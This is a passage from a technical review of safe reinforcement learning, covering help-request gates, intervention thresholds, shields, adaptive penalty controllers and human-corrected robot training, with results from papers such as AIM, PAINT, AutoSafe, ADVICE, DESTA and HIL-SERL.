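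The first method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how much risk each one can add. For instance, if the agent makes 100 mistakes and each adds at most 0.00001 to the risk, together they add at most 0.001.

The distance limit stays the same throughout a run, so an agent in a bounded environment gradually runs out of unfamiliar situations. AIM's percentile does not have this effect, because some stored states are always in the top 5%. The theorem guarantees that the share of steps on which the agent asks for help is smaller in longer runs, but not that requests will stop within a run, since the agent continues to ask at random.

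Requests for help can take a very long time to become rare. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps with requests is T^(−1/6) after T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 10% after a million steps and 1% after a trillion. With ten numbers, the bound is T^(−1/42), which is still about 72% after a million steps and does not reach 10% until 10⁴² steps. It would shrink even more slowly with the 259 numbers that the car in the AIM experiments received at every step. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might need much less help, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

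#### Earning rewards as well as staying safe

The first theorem covers only avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend it to Markov decision processes, where the agent also has to earn rewards and nobody resets it after a mistake. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the agent cannot tell which is which.

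Plaut and colleagues compare an agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under some earlier theories, an agent would count as successful after the wrong choice as long as it then did as well as possible in the bad situation. Plaut and colleagues prove, under assumptions similar to the first theorem's, that the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The bounds still shrink very slowly when describing a situation takes many numbers.

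### Asking for help after getting stuck

Some mistakes that an agent can't reverse are easy for a person to fix. A robot arm that knocks an object off the table can't pick it up again, but a person can put it back in a few seconds. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method for such cases. A classifier estimates whether the robot can still return to its usual starting conditions by itself. If the classifier's output drops below 0.5, the robot asks for a reset.

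To train the classifier, a person has to label states as reversible or irreversible. Every state between an irreversible one and the next reset is also irreversible, so Xie and colleagues have the person use binary search to find the first irreversible state, where the robot got stuck. The person labels the midpoint of the recording, then searches the second half if that state is reversible and the first half if it isn't. Repeating this takes about 17 labels for a recording of 100,000 steps.

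The robot also learns to avoid getting stuck, because the algorithm gives irreversible states a lower reward than any the task can produce. In two simulated tasks, placing a mug and inserting a peg, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Requests became rarer as training went on. This is possible because the threshold for asking is fixed at 0.5 rather than set as a percentile, so a robot that never seems to be stuck never has to ask.

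The classifier also made some harmless mistakes. In a maze, it labelled every area away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the agent could leave. This helped because the agent explored less of the maze. Mistaking an irreversible state for a reversible one is worse. This may happen when the agent first meets a kind of irreversible state late in training, and the agent could then remain stuck for a long time without asking for help.

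PAINT is more a way to reduce supervision than a safety method, because the agent asks for help after the mistake. It would not help the corridor robot, which would ask only after falling down the stairs.

### Asking in conditions the agent has never seen

An agent may also need help for the first time after training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this situation. The agent has mastered its training tasks without help and then faces harder or unfamiliar versions of them, with an expert available. At each step, a separate coordination policy decides whether the agent or the expert acts. This policy must be trained without access to the expert or the new tasks.

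For each step of expert control, the benchmark deducts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert averages 0.1 points per step and α is 0.5, the deduction is 0.05 points. The benchmark combines results for several values of α because users differ in how much they mind being asked for help.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a frequency chosen in advance, did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

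One reason may be that an agent's confidence is a poor guide to when it needs help. To get an upper bound on performance, the researchers trained coordination policies directly on the new tasks with the expert present. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when given observations of the environment than when given only the agent's internal signals, such as the probabilities it gave to each action. The agent had been trained only to do its tasks, and apparently learned little about when it would fail. This is a problem for any gate that relies on the agent's uncertainty.

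Random requests for help succeed on the benchmark because it measures average reward, which help at a random moment can improve. They are not a good safety measure, because an agent that asks on a random 10% of steps will fail to ask at 90% of its dangerous moments.

To choose thresholds without access to the new tasks, Danesh and colleagues simulated the new conditions by training a weak agent on only a few of the training tasks and using the fully trained agent as its expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. In 10 environments, though, the policies trained directly on the new tasks did substantially better, so simple thresholds on confidence or unfamiliarity probably miss a lot of useful information.

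### Helpers who make mistakes

AIM assumes that the expert always acts correctly. The theorems allow for a mentor who makes mistakes, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if a high-stakes application lacks a mentor who is almost perfectly safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan try to get useful help from people who are bad at the task, assuming that they can still judge what they see. In their method, AGSA, one agent learns the task and another, the gating agent, decides when to call the person. After each call, the person says whether it was justified, takes control for a few steps, and says whether this attempt went better than the previous one.

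The gating agent learns from these judgements. As in RLIF, the learning agent receives a penalty for the step before each intervention and does not copy the person's actions. Keeping the two agents separate is sensible because an agent that both received the penalty and controlled the requests could avoid the penalty by never asking for help.

In one set of tests, the helpers were programs that performed at about 20%, 50% or 100% of the best level. A simulated two-legged walker trained with the weakest helper scored 114, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. With the same helper, EnsembleDAgger scored −9 because it copied the helper's actions. However, the simulated judgements were probably more reliable than a real person's, because they came from the task's true rewards and from value estimates.

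Xue and colleagues also ran a driving test with students who had little or no experience of the simulator. Random delays and changes of speed made the car harder to control. After training, the AGSA car driving alone reached its destination 40% of the time, compared with 19% for RLIF, 17% for PVP and 0% for EnsembleDAgger. AGSA involved the students in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, while RLIF and PVP required their attention throughout.

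During training, the AGSA car had a total safety cost of 51 for collisions and leaving the road, compared with 63 for RLIF. But when the cars drove unaided after training, AGSA's cost per drive was 5.8, compared with 3.9 for RLIF. The AGSA car also earned more reward per drive, so it may have driven further and had more opportunities to crash. RLIF's lower cost is still a reason to prefer it if only unaided safety matters.

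A helper may also be unable to solve the problem, in which case asking wastes their time. *When and What to Teach* (2026) addresses this for agents that carry out tasks on websites. Its gate uses the results of earlier requests to estimate whether the teacher could fix the current failure.

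## Moving intervention thresholds and unstable learning

An intervention threshold determines how much help an agent gets, but it can also destabilize learning, causing the agent's performance to fluctuate or stop improving. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, with an agent learning to run a simulated power grid.

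### Revising a power-grid agent's worst decisions

The agent had to keep the grid running without overloading its lines. It did this by changing how the lines connect inside substations, which sends power along different routes. The smaller of two test grids had 36 substations, 59 lines and 22 generators, with about 60,000 possible switching actions. The larger had 186 lines, 62 generators and about 70,000 possible actions.

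The agent acted every five minutes of simulated time and trained for 10,000 steps. Every 200 steps, a language model reviewed stored decisions that had received a reward below 0.3. It read a description of the overloaded lines, the abnormal voltages and the agent's action, and proposed a different action. The simulator ran this action from the same starting state and stored the result next to the original. The language model therefore changed the agent's training data but never its live actions, and the trained agent could run without it.

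The table compares the full method with four others. Soft actor-critic (SAC) had no help. The second method replaced the language model with physics-based rules that tested a few corrective actions one step ahead. ACE was an earlier method whose language model received no explicit safety information. The percentages are the shares of steps with at least one overloaded line or one voltage outside its limits.

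| Method | Small grid: steps survived | Overloads | Bad voltages | Large grid: steps survived | Overloads | Bad voltages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 518 | 2.49% | 7.07% | 92 | 1.03% | 4.34% |
| Physics rules | 514 | 0.45% | 3.99% | 69 | 0.94% | 4.98% |
| ACE | 619 | 1.38% | 2.46% | 190 | 0.85% | 6.79% |
| ACE with a safety estimate | 684 | 1.50% | 3.67% | 271 | 0.49% | 3.11% |
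| Full method | 1,028 | 0.82% | 1.44% | 357 | 0.42% | 1.73% |

The full method kept the small grid running for about 86 hours, twice as long as SAC did. The physics rules resulted in the fewest overloads on that grid, but it collapsed about as early as it did with no help.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the reward threshold. A higher threshold means more interventions, because the language model revises decisions that score below it. A threshold of 0.3 gave the highest reward and the longest survival. At 0.1, the language model corrected too few decisions to help much. At 0.5 or more, it revised a large share of them, and learning became unstable. Changing how often the language model intervened had a similar effect. Reviews much more often than every 200 steps made the agent's behaviour oscillate, while reviews every 800 to 1,000 steps came too late to correct bad habits.

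Zhang and colleagues think that frequent revisions interrupted the agent's own learning, which is plausible, but the test does not establish how. Each run also kept its threshold fixed, but the number of interventions could still fall as the agent improved and fewer decisions scored below 0.3. AIM's quantile, by contrast, always selects about 5% of stored states.

### The environment changes with the gate

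Changing the gate is one source of instability because it also changes the environment the agent is learning about, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. This is why Oh and colleagues' convergence result assumes a fixed filter.

Suppose the corridor robot has stored 99 attempts to step towards the stairs. Each time, the gate moved it forward instead, and it lost the usual 1 point. Somebody then raises the risk threshold, the next attempt goes through, and the robot falls and loses 1,000 points. If the learner credits the proposed action, its average for that action is now about −11, although the true value has become −1,000. If the old records stay in storage, the robot would have to fall 99 times before the average got halfway to −1,000.

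Crediting the executed action avoids these false records, since a step off the edge has the same result whatever the gate's setting. But the robot's estimates for earlier steps can still become outdated when the setting changes, because standing next to the stairs is fairly safe with a strict gate and much less safe with a lenient one.

The power-grid study avoided false records because the simulator produced a real result for every revised action. But raising the threshold changed which actions appeared most often in the agent's training data. Such a shift can also make learning harder, especially if the new data contain many actions that the agent's own policy would rarely choose.

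### Control that flips back and forth

A gate with a sharp boundary can also cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the agent and the fallback. For example, a cart might be allowed to move only within half a metre of the centre of a track. When the agent pushes the cart to the boundary, the gate switches to a fallback controller, which pushes it back. Once the cart is inside the boundary, the agent takes over and pushes it outwards again. ThriftyDAgger's stricter condition for handing back control makes chattering less likely.

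In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how such a boundary affects learning. Their agent had to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to a target. The fallback controller always steered towards the centre of the track, so it conflicted with the agent when the target was 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre.

With these off-centre targets and a hard gate, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. Around the same time, errors in the agent's value estimates rose sharply. Action aliasing is probably part of the reason, since the fallback action is the same whatever the agent proposes. The sudden switches also make the results of the agent's actions harder for a neural network to predict.

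Cao and colleagues' method, AutoSafe, replaces the switch with a gradual blend:

executed action = (1 − w) × agent's action + w × safe action

The weight w depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 when the system is clearly safe and 0 at the boundary:

w = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The agent learns the value of p, which controls how late the safe action takes over. When m is 0.5, the safe action's weight w is 0.38 if p is 1 but only 0.007 if p is 10. When m is 0.1, w is 0.85 if p is 1 and 0.37 if p is 10. The blend also reduces the agent's random exploration near danger. A weight of 0.85 shrinks the random part of its action to 15% of its usual size.

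The advantage was greatest for a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft that had to fly to a target. Cao and colleagues varied how far inside the certified safe region the safe controller took full control. It took full control only at the region's edge when the setting was 0, and did all the flying when the setting was 1. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Setting | Blend: return | Blend: violations | Hard gate: return | Hard gate: violations |
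| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 498 | 1.0 | 143 | 53.6 |
| 0.25 | 564 | 0.2 | 14 | 30.4 |
| 0.5 | 741 | 0 | 18 | 50.0 |
| 0.75 | 694 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

At a setting of 0.75, the hard gate stopped the violations, but the aircraft hardly did better than the safe controller flying alone. The blend left the agent enough control to learn the task at the same setting.

Results on other tasks were less one-sided. The hard gate did slightly better at regulating blood glucose, and at a setting of 0.75 it earned more reward with a four-legged robot. The comparison also cannot show which of Cao and colleagues' changes helped most, because the blend removes the switch, gives the agent a learning signal during interventions, and makes it explore less near danger.

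Blending the agent's action with the safe controller's can be unsafe even when each action is safe on its own. For example, if the agent's action steers left around a tree and the controller's steers right, their average goes straight into the tree.

### Corrections based on old data

A threshold that adjusts itself can become unstable if it reacts to outdated information. The following example is invented. A program tries to keep an agent's intervention rate at 20% by moving the threshold after every batch of training. Let x be the gap between the actual and target rates, in percentage points. The program corrects k times the gap it observed d updates ago:

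next x = x − k × (x observed d updates ago)

Suppose the actual rate has been 25% for a while, so x is 5, and k is 1.2.

| Update | Gap with no delay (d = 0) | Gap with a delay of one update (d = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −7 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −5.8 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −5.0 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −12.8 |

The first correction is the same in both cases. At the second update, the delayed program still receives the old gap of 5, so it takes off another 6 points even though the rate is already below target. By the time it receives the new figure, it has a much larger error to correct.

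Without a delay, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − k, so the gap dies out for any k between 0 and 2. With a delay of one update, trying a solution of the form x = zⁿ gives

z² − z + k = 0

When k is above ¼, the two solutions are complex numbers of magnitude √k, so the swings die out only if k is below 1. When k is 1.2, they grow by about 10% per update. With a delay of ten updates, the limit on k drops to about 0.15.

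In real training, delays can come from averaging over past episodes or from an overseer that takes time to answer. The agent may also need thousands of steps to adapt to a new threshold. A program that keeps adjusting the threshold before the agent has adapted may correct the same problem several times.

### A penalty that overshoots

The adjustable penalty weight on harm from the first section can overshoot even when its data are fresh, because it is in effect a running total of how far past harm exceeded the limit. If the agent exceeds the limit by 4 points for five updates, and each update adds the full excess, the weight rises by 20. The weight peaks when harm returns to the limit, and it starts to fall only once the agent has become more cautious than necessary. When it has fallen far enough, the agent may exceed the limit again.

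*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on a simulated car that incurred a cost for every step it spent in a hazard. The costs of the penalty-based methods sometimes oscillated considerably in this way.

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, point to a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). PID stands for proportional–integral–derivative, a standard type of controller that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. If e is the excess cost, the price becomes

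λ = K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (change in e)

with a minimum of 0. The ordinary rule has only the middle term. The first term reacts immediately and disappears as soon as the excess does. In the example above, with K_P = 3, it would add 12 to the price while the agent was 4 points over the limit and nothing once it was back within it. The last term raises the price while costs are increasing, possibly before they reach the limit.

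Because the first term supplies part of the penalty weight, the sum of past excesses does not have to grow as large, which reduces the overshoot. However, the designers have to choose three constants instead of one, and a badly chosen K_D can make the penalty weight react to random noise in the cost.

### Keeping a record of earlier corrections

A delayed program can also avoid overcorrecting by keeping a record of its past corrections. In the invented example, the program receives a gap of 5 at the second update. If its record shows that it has taken off 6 points since that measurement, it can calculate that the current gap is −1. It then adds 1.2 points and reaches 0.2, as it would without the delay. This requires a good estimate of each correction's effect, which is harder to get when the correction acts through a learning agent.

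*AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record. A language model monitors a training run and adjusts settings such as the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the weights on different rewards, but it does not control the agent's individual actions. With each change, it notes what it expects to happen, and the software later adds what happened. The language model receives this history before its next decision.

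The design also guards against overcorrection by giving each setting a permitted range and limiting how far one decision can move it. The second limit works somewhat like a small k, because even a badly mistaken decision can change only so much at once. Training continues while the language model is working, so its answer may be based on outdated measurements. In an experiment on training a small text generator, the software discarded any answer that arrived more than 500 training steps after the request.

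Rao and Advani also tested the system on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target safely, using two deliberately poor sets of training settings. The language model's adjustments raised the share of safe successes from 41% to 71% with the overly cautious settings and from 12% to 76% with the overly aggressive ones. The same instructions worked in both cases, so the language model apparently identified which way to adjust the settings.

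Each figure averages only three runs, and the comparison was with bad settings left uncorrected. A simple automatic rule might also have done well. Rao and Advani say their aim was to show that the approach is feasible, not that it beats specialised methods. The results also do not show how much of the benefit came from the history, the limits or the language model's general knowledge.

### Tightening a shield after recent accidents

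ADVICE, proposed by Bethell and colleagues, adjusts the threshold K of a learned shield according to the agent's recent accidents. The agent, a simulated car, first drives for 1,000 episodes without protection. A neural network then learns to place dangerous state-action pairs far from safe ones on a two-dimensional map. When the car proposes an action, the shield finds the five nearest examples on the map and allows the action if at least K of them are safe. Otherwise, it substitutes the allowed action to which the agent assigns the highest value. If it finds no safe alternative, the original action goes through.

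K starts at 4 and can vary between 3 and 5. After each episode, the software compares r, the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a violation, with q, the share for the last 25. It also calculates the spread

s = √(q(1 − q))

- If r > q + s, K goes up by 1 and the shield becomes stricter.
- If r < q − s, K goes down by 1.
- Otherwise, K stays the same.

Suppose the car has crashed once in the last 3 episodes and not at all in the 22 before. Then r is 0.33, q is 0.04 and s is 0.20, so r exceeds q + s, which is 0.24, and the shield becomes stricter. With one more crash in those 22 episodes, q + s would be 0.35, and the shield would not become stricter. The rule compares the agent with its own record, so an agent that crashes regularly has to get noticeably worse before the shield becomes stricter.

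The rule for relaxing the shield depends heavily on old data. When crashes are rare, q − s is negative, and r can never fall below it. In an example run with a longer window of 10 episodes, K instead went down when r equaled q − s, 11 episodes after a crash, once the crash had dropped out of the window. A single accident can therefore keep the shield strict even when it no longer reflects how the agent drives.

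To find out how much this matters, Bethell and colleagues tried different window lengths. The table shows the average number of changes to K and of safety violations in 1,000 episodes.

| Recent window | Changes to K, longer window of 10 | Violations | Changes to K, longer window of 25 | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 episodes | 116 | 50 | 28 | 58 |
| 3 episodes | 29 | 52 | 19 | 54 |
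| 4 episodes | 2 | 55 | 18 | 50 |

A threshold that moved 116 times was no more dangerous than one that moved twice. This may be because K has only three possible values and changes by one at a time, which keeps swings small. But the result also suggests that moving the threshold achieved little. With windows of 4 and 10 episodes, K stayed at 3 for about 950 episodes, so the shield was practically fixed, and the number of violations was similar.

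Once the shield was on, ADVICE as a whole roughly halved violations compared with earlier methods, though the car took longer routes and earned less reward. That comparison leaves out the 1,000 episodes before the shield was turned on. Turning it on sooner reduces early crashes, but the shield then has fewer examples to learn from and works less well.

Bethell and colleagues also offer a proof that a moving threshold does better than a fixed one in the long run. The proof relies on K settling near its best value, which is hard to reconcile with 116 changes in 1,000 episodes.

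### Introducing a learned shield gradually

Another way to avoid unstable feedback is to move the threshold on a fixed schedule. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) does this with a shield that relies on the agent's learned world model. The shield simulates several possible futures and blocks an action if too many of them contain a violation.

Early in training, the model may be badly wrong. If it labels every state as unsafe, the shield blocks every action the agent proposes, and the agent explores too little to collect the data that would correct the model. Brorholt and colleagues faced a similar problem with cautious shields and let some random moves bypass them.

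He and colleagues instead leave the shield off until the model has had time to learn. In a small grid world with forbidden squares, they used this schedule:

- For the first 10 episodes, the shield was off.
- Until episode 20, it was on in every third episode.
- Until episode 30, it was on in every second episode.
- After that, it was always on.

They also lowered the threshold steadily during training. At first, the shield blocked an action only if more than half of the simulated futures were unsafe, but by the end one in eight was enough.

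Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained with the schedule consistently earned more reward than agents whose shield was on from the start. He and colleagues did not report how many violations each group had in this comparison, so the faster learning may have come with more early accidents. Over all of training, agents with the scheduled shield averaged 1,262 violations, compared with 2,306 for agents with no shield. After training, with the shield still on, they averaged 0.3 violations per episode, compared with 2.25 for the unshielded agents.

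Carr and colleagues used the opposite schedule, starting with full protection and gradually removing it. Their shield was correct from the start, so they had no reason to delay it. The schedule used by He and colleagues makes sense only when the shield has to learn what is dangerous and early accidents are acceptable. A fixed timetable can't change too much in response to old data, but it also can't be adjusted if the model is still poor when the shield comes on.

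### When the agent and the overseer learn together

It can be acceptable for an overseer to keep changing while the agent is learning, at least under certain conditions. DESTA, the method of Mguni and colleagues, is an example. It uses a task agent that tries to earn reward and a safety agent that tries to prevent violations. The safety agent can take control at any step, and it sees what the task agent is about to do before deciding whether to step in.

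Each intervention costs the safety agent a fixed amount c. It tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of

−(cost of violations) − c × (1 if it intervenes, 0 if not)

Suppose a violation has a cost of 1, c is 0.05, and an intervention affects only the immediate risk. If intervening would reduce the chance of a violation from 8% to 1%, it would lower the expected cost of violations by 0.07, which is more than c, so the safety agent intervenes. If it would reduce the chance from 3% to 1%, it would lower the expected cost by only 0.02, so the safety agent leaves the task agent in control.

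The fixed cost gives the safety agent a stable basis for its decisions even as its behaviour changes. If the task agent learns to avoid danger, interventions are worth less and should become rarer, since there is no target rate to maintain. The safety agent also takes no random exploratory actions while it is in control, which removes one source of accidents during interventions.

Mguni and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning converges to a stable solution of this two-agent game. The proof covers linear value estimates (weighted sums of chosen features), so it does not extend to large neural networks. They present the result mainly as a guarantee for adding a safety agent to an already trained task policy. Because that policy stays fixed, the safety agent's environment does not keep changing as it learns.

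The evidence for letting both agents learn at the same time comes from experiments. Mguni and colleagues report better results than leading methods in Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander. Joint learning can therefore work in small environments, but a designer still has to choose c. If c is too high, the safety agent will allow accidents rather than intervene.

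## Robots corrected by people during training

Most of the methods described so far were tested in simulation, where a failed attempt does little harm. On a real robot arm, every minute of training takes up someone's time, and a bad move can break something. One solution is to have a person watch the arm while it practises and take over when it goes wrong. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system of this kind that was used to teach robot arms to assemble computer parts, furniture and a car dashboard. Several systems from 2026 keep the basic set-up but change who intervenes or what the robot learns from a correction.

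### One training run with HIL-SERL

In one task, the arm has to push a memory card into a narrow slot on a computer's motherboard. The operator first moves the arm with a SpaceMouse, a 3D hand controller, and collects about 200 images of finished insertions and 1,000 of unfinished ones. This takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the card is in the slot and 0 otherwise. The classifier was 97% accurate on this task. The operator also records 20 complete demonstrations.

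The arm then starts to practise from slightly different positions. It chooses a movement ten times a second, and each attempt lasts at most ten seconds. The operator takes over if the arm gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from. The operator judges when to step in, as there is no written threshold.

Early takeovers are long and frequent, and show the arm how to finish from many different positions. Later ones are brief corrections. On this task, training took 1.5 hours and collected 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of movement. The rest of the time went to resets, pauses and computation. The intervention rate eventually fell to 0%, although this is weak evidence by itself because the operators deliberately stepped in less as the arm improved.

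### How the robot learns from a takeover

The software keeps two stores of data. The first starts with the demonstrations, and the second collects every step of training. Only the person's steps are also added to the first. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so the robot trains on corrections more often than on its own actions.

Suppose the first store holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 1,000 correction steps, and the second holds 10,000 steps, including the same 1,000 corrections. The chance of drawing a particular robot step is 0.5/10,000. For a particular correction it is 0.5/10,000 + 0.5/3,000, which is more than four times as high.

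The robot learns the value of the actions the arm carried out, whether the robot or the person chose them. Unlike an RLIF agent, it receives no penalty for a takeover. It also doesn't have to copy the person, so it can find faster ways to do the task. Rewards shrink by 3% per step, so finishing the insertion in 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23, compared with 0.97⁸³ ≈ 0.08 for 8.3 seconds.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. These takeovers lead the robot to overestimate the value of its situation, which can make learning unstable. The overestimate probably arises because the robot learns that success often follows from a certain position, when only the person can succeed from there.

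### Success rates and training times

The table shows six of the tasks. HG-DAgger, which copies the person's corrections, had the same number of training episodes and roughly as many interventions.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
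| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Attaching a dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt (two arms) | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Each result comes from 100 trials, so even a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, with 95% confidence. The robots also assembled a whole IKEA shelf in all 10 attempts, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

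The corrections seem to have been essential for some tasks. Without them, but with ten times as many demonstrations, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never attached the dashboard panel, though it still flipped an object in a pan every time. Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical for teaching a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, so it learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts. It succeeded in all 100 trials.

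### Starting a recovery before the person has to

Operators often take over when the arm is in no danger but has stopped making progress. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that is meant to detect this and get the arm moving again without an operator.

A network first learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts to estimate progress, V, which should rise from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. The system then calculates how far recent progress has fallen short of 0.005 per step:

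R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − gain in V made i steps ago)

The sum covers the last eight steps, from i = 0 to i = 7. A second network predicts R, and the system converts the prediction into a score:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−R))

Recovery starts when the score reaches the intervention threshold of 0.5, which happens when R reaches 0. For this to happen, the arm's average recent progress has to drop to 0.005 per step or less. At that rate, a whole task would take 200 steps, about five times as many as the 42 steps of one successful memory card insertion. A low V alone does not trigger a recovery, because an arm often passes through unpromising positions while gripping or aligning something.

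The scores can be so close to the threshold that a small error in the estimates could change the decision. If V has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, R is about 0.017 and the score is 0.504, so recovery starts. If V has instead risen to 0.4 by 0.02 per step, the score is 0.487, so recovery doesn't start.

Once recovery starts, the system searches its memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation and picks a better position that the arm reached later in the same attempt. A separate policy then moves the arm towards that position in a short series of corrective movements, which also become training data. The person can still take over if the arm does something unsafe or runs into an unfamiliar problem.

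On five tasks with a real robot arm, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL lowered the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, averaged over three training runs. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but each figure comes from only 20 test attempts per task, so the difference could easily be due to chance. HIL-SERL succeeded at memory card insertion 85% of the time in these tests and 100% of the time in the original HIL-SERL experiments.

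The fall in human control doesn't necessarily mean that the policy needed less help, because the 14.6% excludes steps controlled by the recovery policy. That figure also excludes the human work behind the earlier recordings. The description of the final tests doesn't specify whether automatic recovery was off, so the 88% may not be the policy's unaided performance.

### Treating a correction as a preference

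When a person takes over from a robot, the correction shows that they preferred their action to the one the robot was about to take, even though a hurried correction may not be the best possible move. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison in training. A person decides when to intervene, as in HIL-SERL, and the software stores both the person's action and the one the robot proposed.

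The robot learns from task rewards in the usual way, but also tries to minimise

β(s) × (distance from its action to the person's − distance from its action to the rejected one)

where β(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. Suppose the robot proposes moving 3 millimetres to the right and the person moves it 1 millimetre to the left. Along that line, moving left by 1 millimetre or by 2 gives the same difference, −4. The correction therefore teaches the robot which way to go and leaves the task reward to settle how far.

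In situations where the person intervened, the training target for β is

1/(1 + e^(−A))

where A is the estimated value of the person's action minus the estimated value of the action the robot would take now. If the person's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's is worth 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the robot improves until its action is worth 0.8 too, the target falls to 0.5. With a reward of 1 for success, values mostly stay between 0 and 1, so this target can't fall far below 0.27. A second rule pushes β towards 0 in situations that the robot goes through without help.

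Mo and colleagues tested the finished policies with no human intervention. SiLRI is another method that learns from rewards and corrections, but it imitates the person's actions.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressing a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

The OHP-RL paper doesn't give the number of trials. It reports human effort only as graphs of the intervention rate. On the bell task, this rate fell faster with OHP-RL than with the other methods.

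OHP-RL's advantage over SiLRI was clearer when the corrections were less helpful. In another sandbag test, the operator moved the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate dropped from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. This matters for safety because an overseer trying to prevent an accident may have no time to work out the best way to finish the task.

The value comparison may matter less than it seems. The robot succeeded on the bell task only 76% of the time when β was fixed at 0.5 everywhere. When β had a constant target of 0.5 where the person intervened and could still fall elsewhere, the robot succeeded every time, although it was slower than with the full method. Most of the benefit on this task may therefore come from reducing the influence of corrections where the robot no longer needs them.

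### Crediting the robot only for its own work

When a robot and a person each control part of an attempt, it is hard to tell whose actions led to the result. Suppose a robot gets a bag stuck during its first 80 steps, a person frees it during the next 40, and the robot finishes the job in the last 80. If the software marks all 200 steps as part of a success, the robot learns to repeat the mistake that made the person step in.

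*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called HABC. If a person intervenes, only the robot's steps after the last intervention count toward the success or failure. If the person finishes the task, none of the robot's steps count. The person's steps serve as examples for the robot to copy.

HABC improves a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It trains the model to copy its own successful steps, but gives some of them more weight than others. To set the weights, it estimates the probability p of success and the number of steps remaining:

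weight = 1 + tanh((1 − p) × A_v + p × A_e)

A_v measures how much a step improved the chance of success. A_e is how many steps closer to the goal the robot got, minus the one step it took. When p is low, the weight depends mostly on whether the robot is recovering, and when p is high, it depends mostly on speed. For example, if p is 0.9 and A_v is 0, a step that makes no progress gets a weight of 0.28, and one that brings the robot two steps closer to the goal gets 1.72. Failed attempts help train the estimate of p, but the model doesn't copy steps from them.

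The experiments used a two-armed robot on three tasks: putting a marker in a pencil pouch and zipping it up, standing up a flat paper bag and putting a bottle in it, and packing three items into a snack bag and pulling the drawstring. Training began with 200 demonstrations per task and continued in rounds of 100 attempts by the robot. An operator took over and completed the task in about half of the attempts that were failing.

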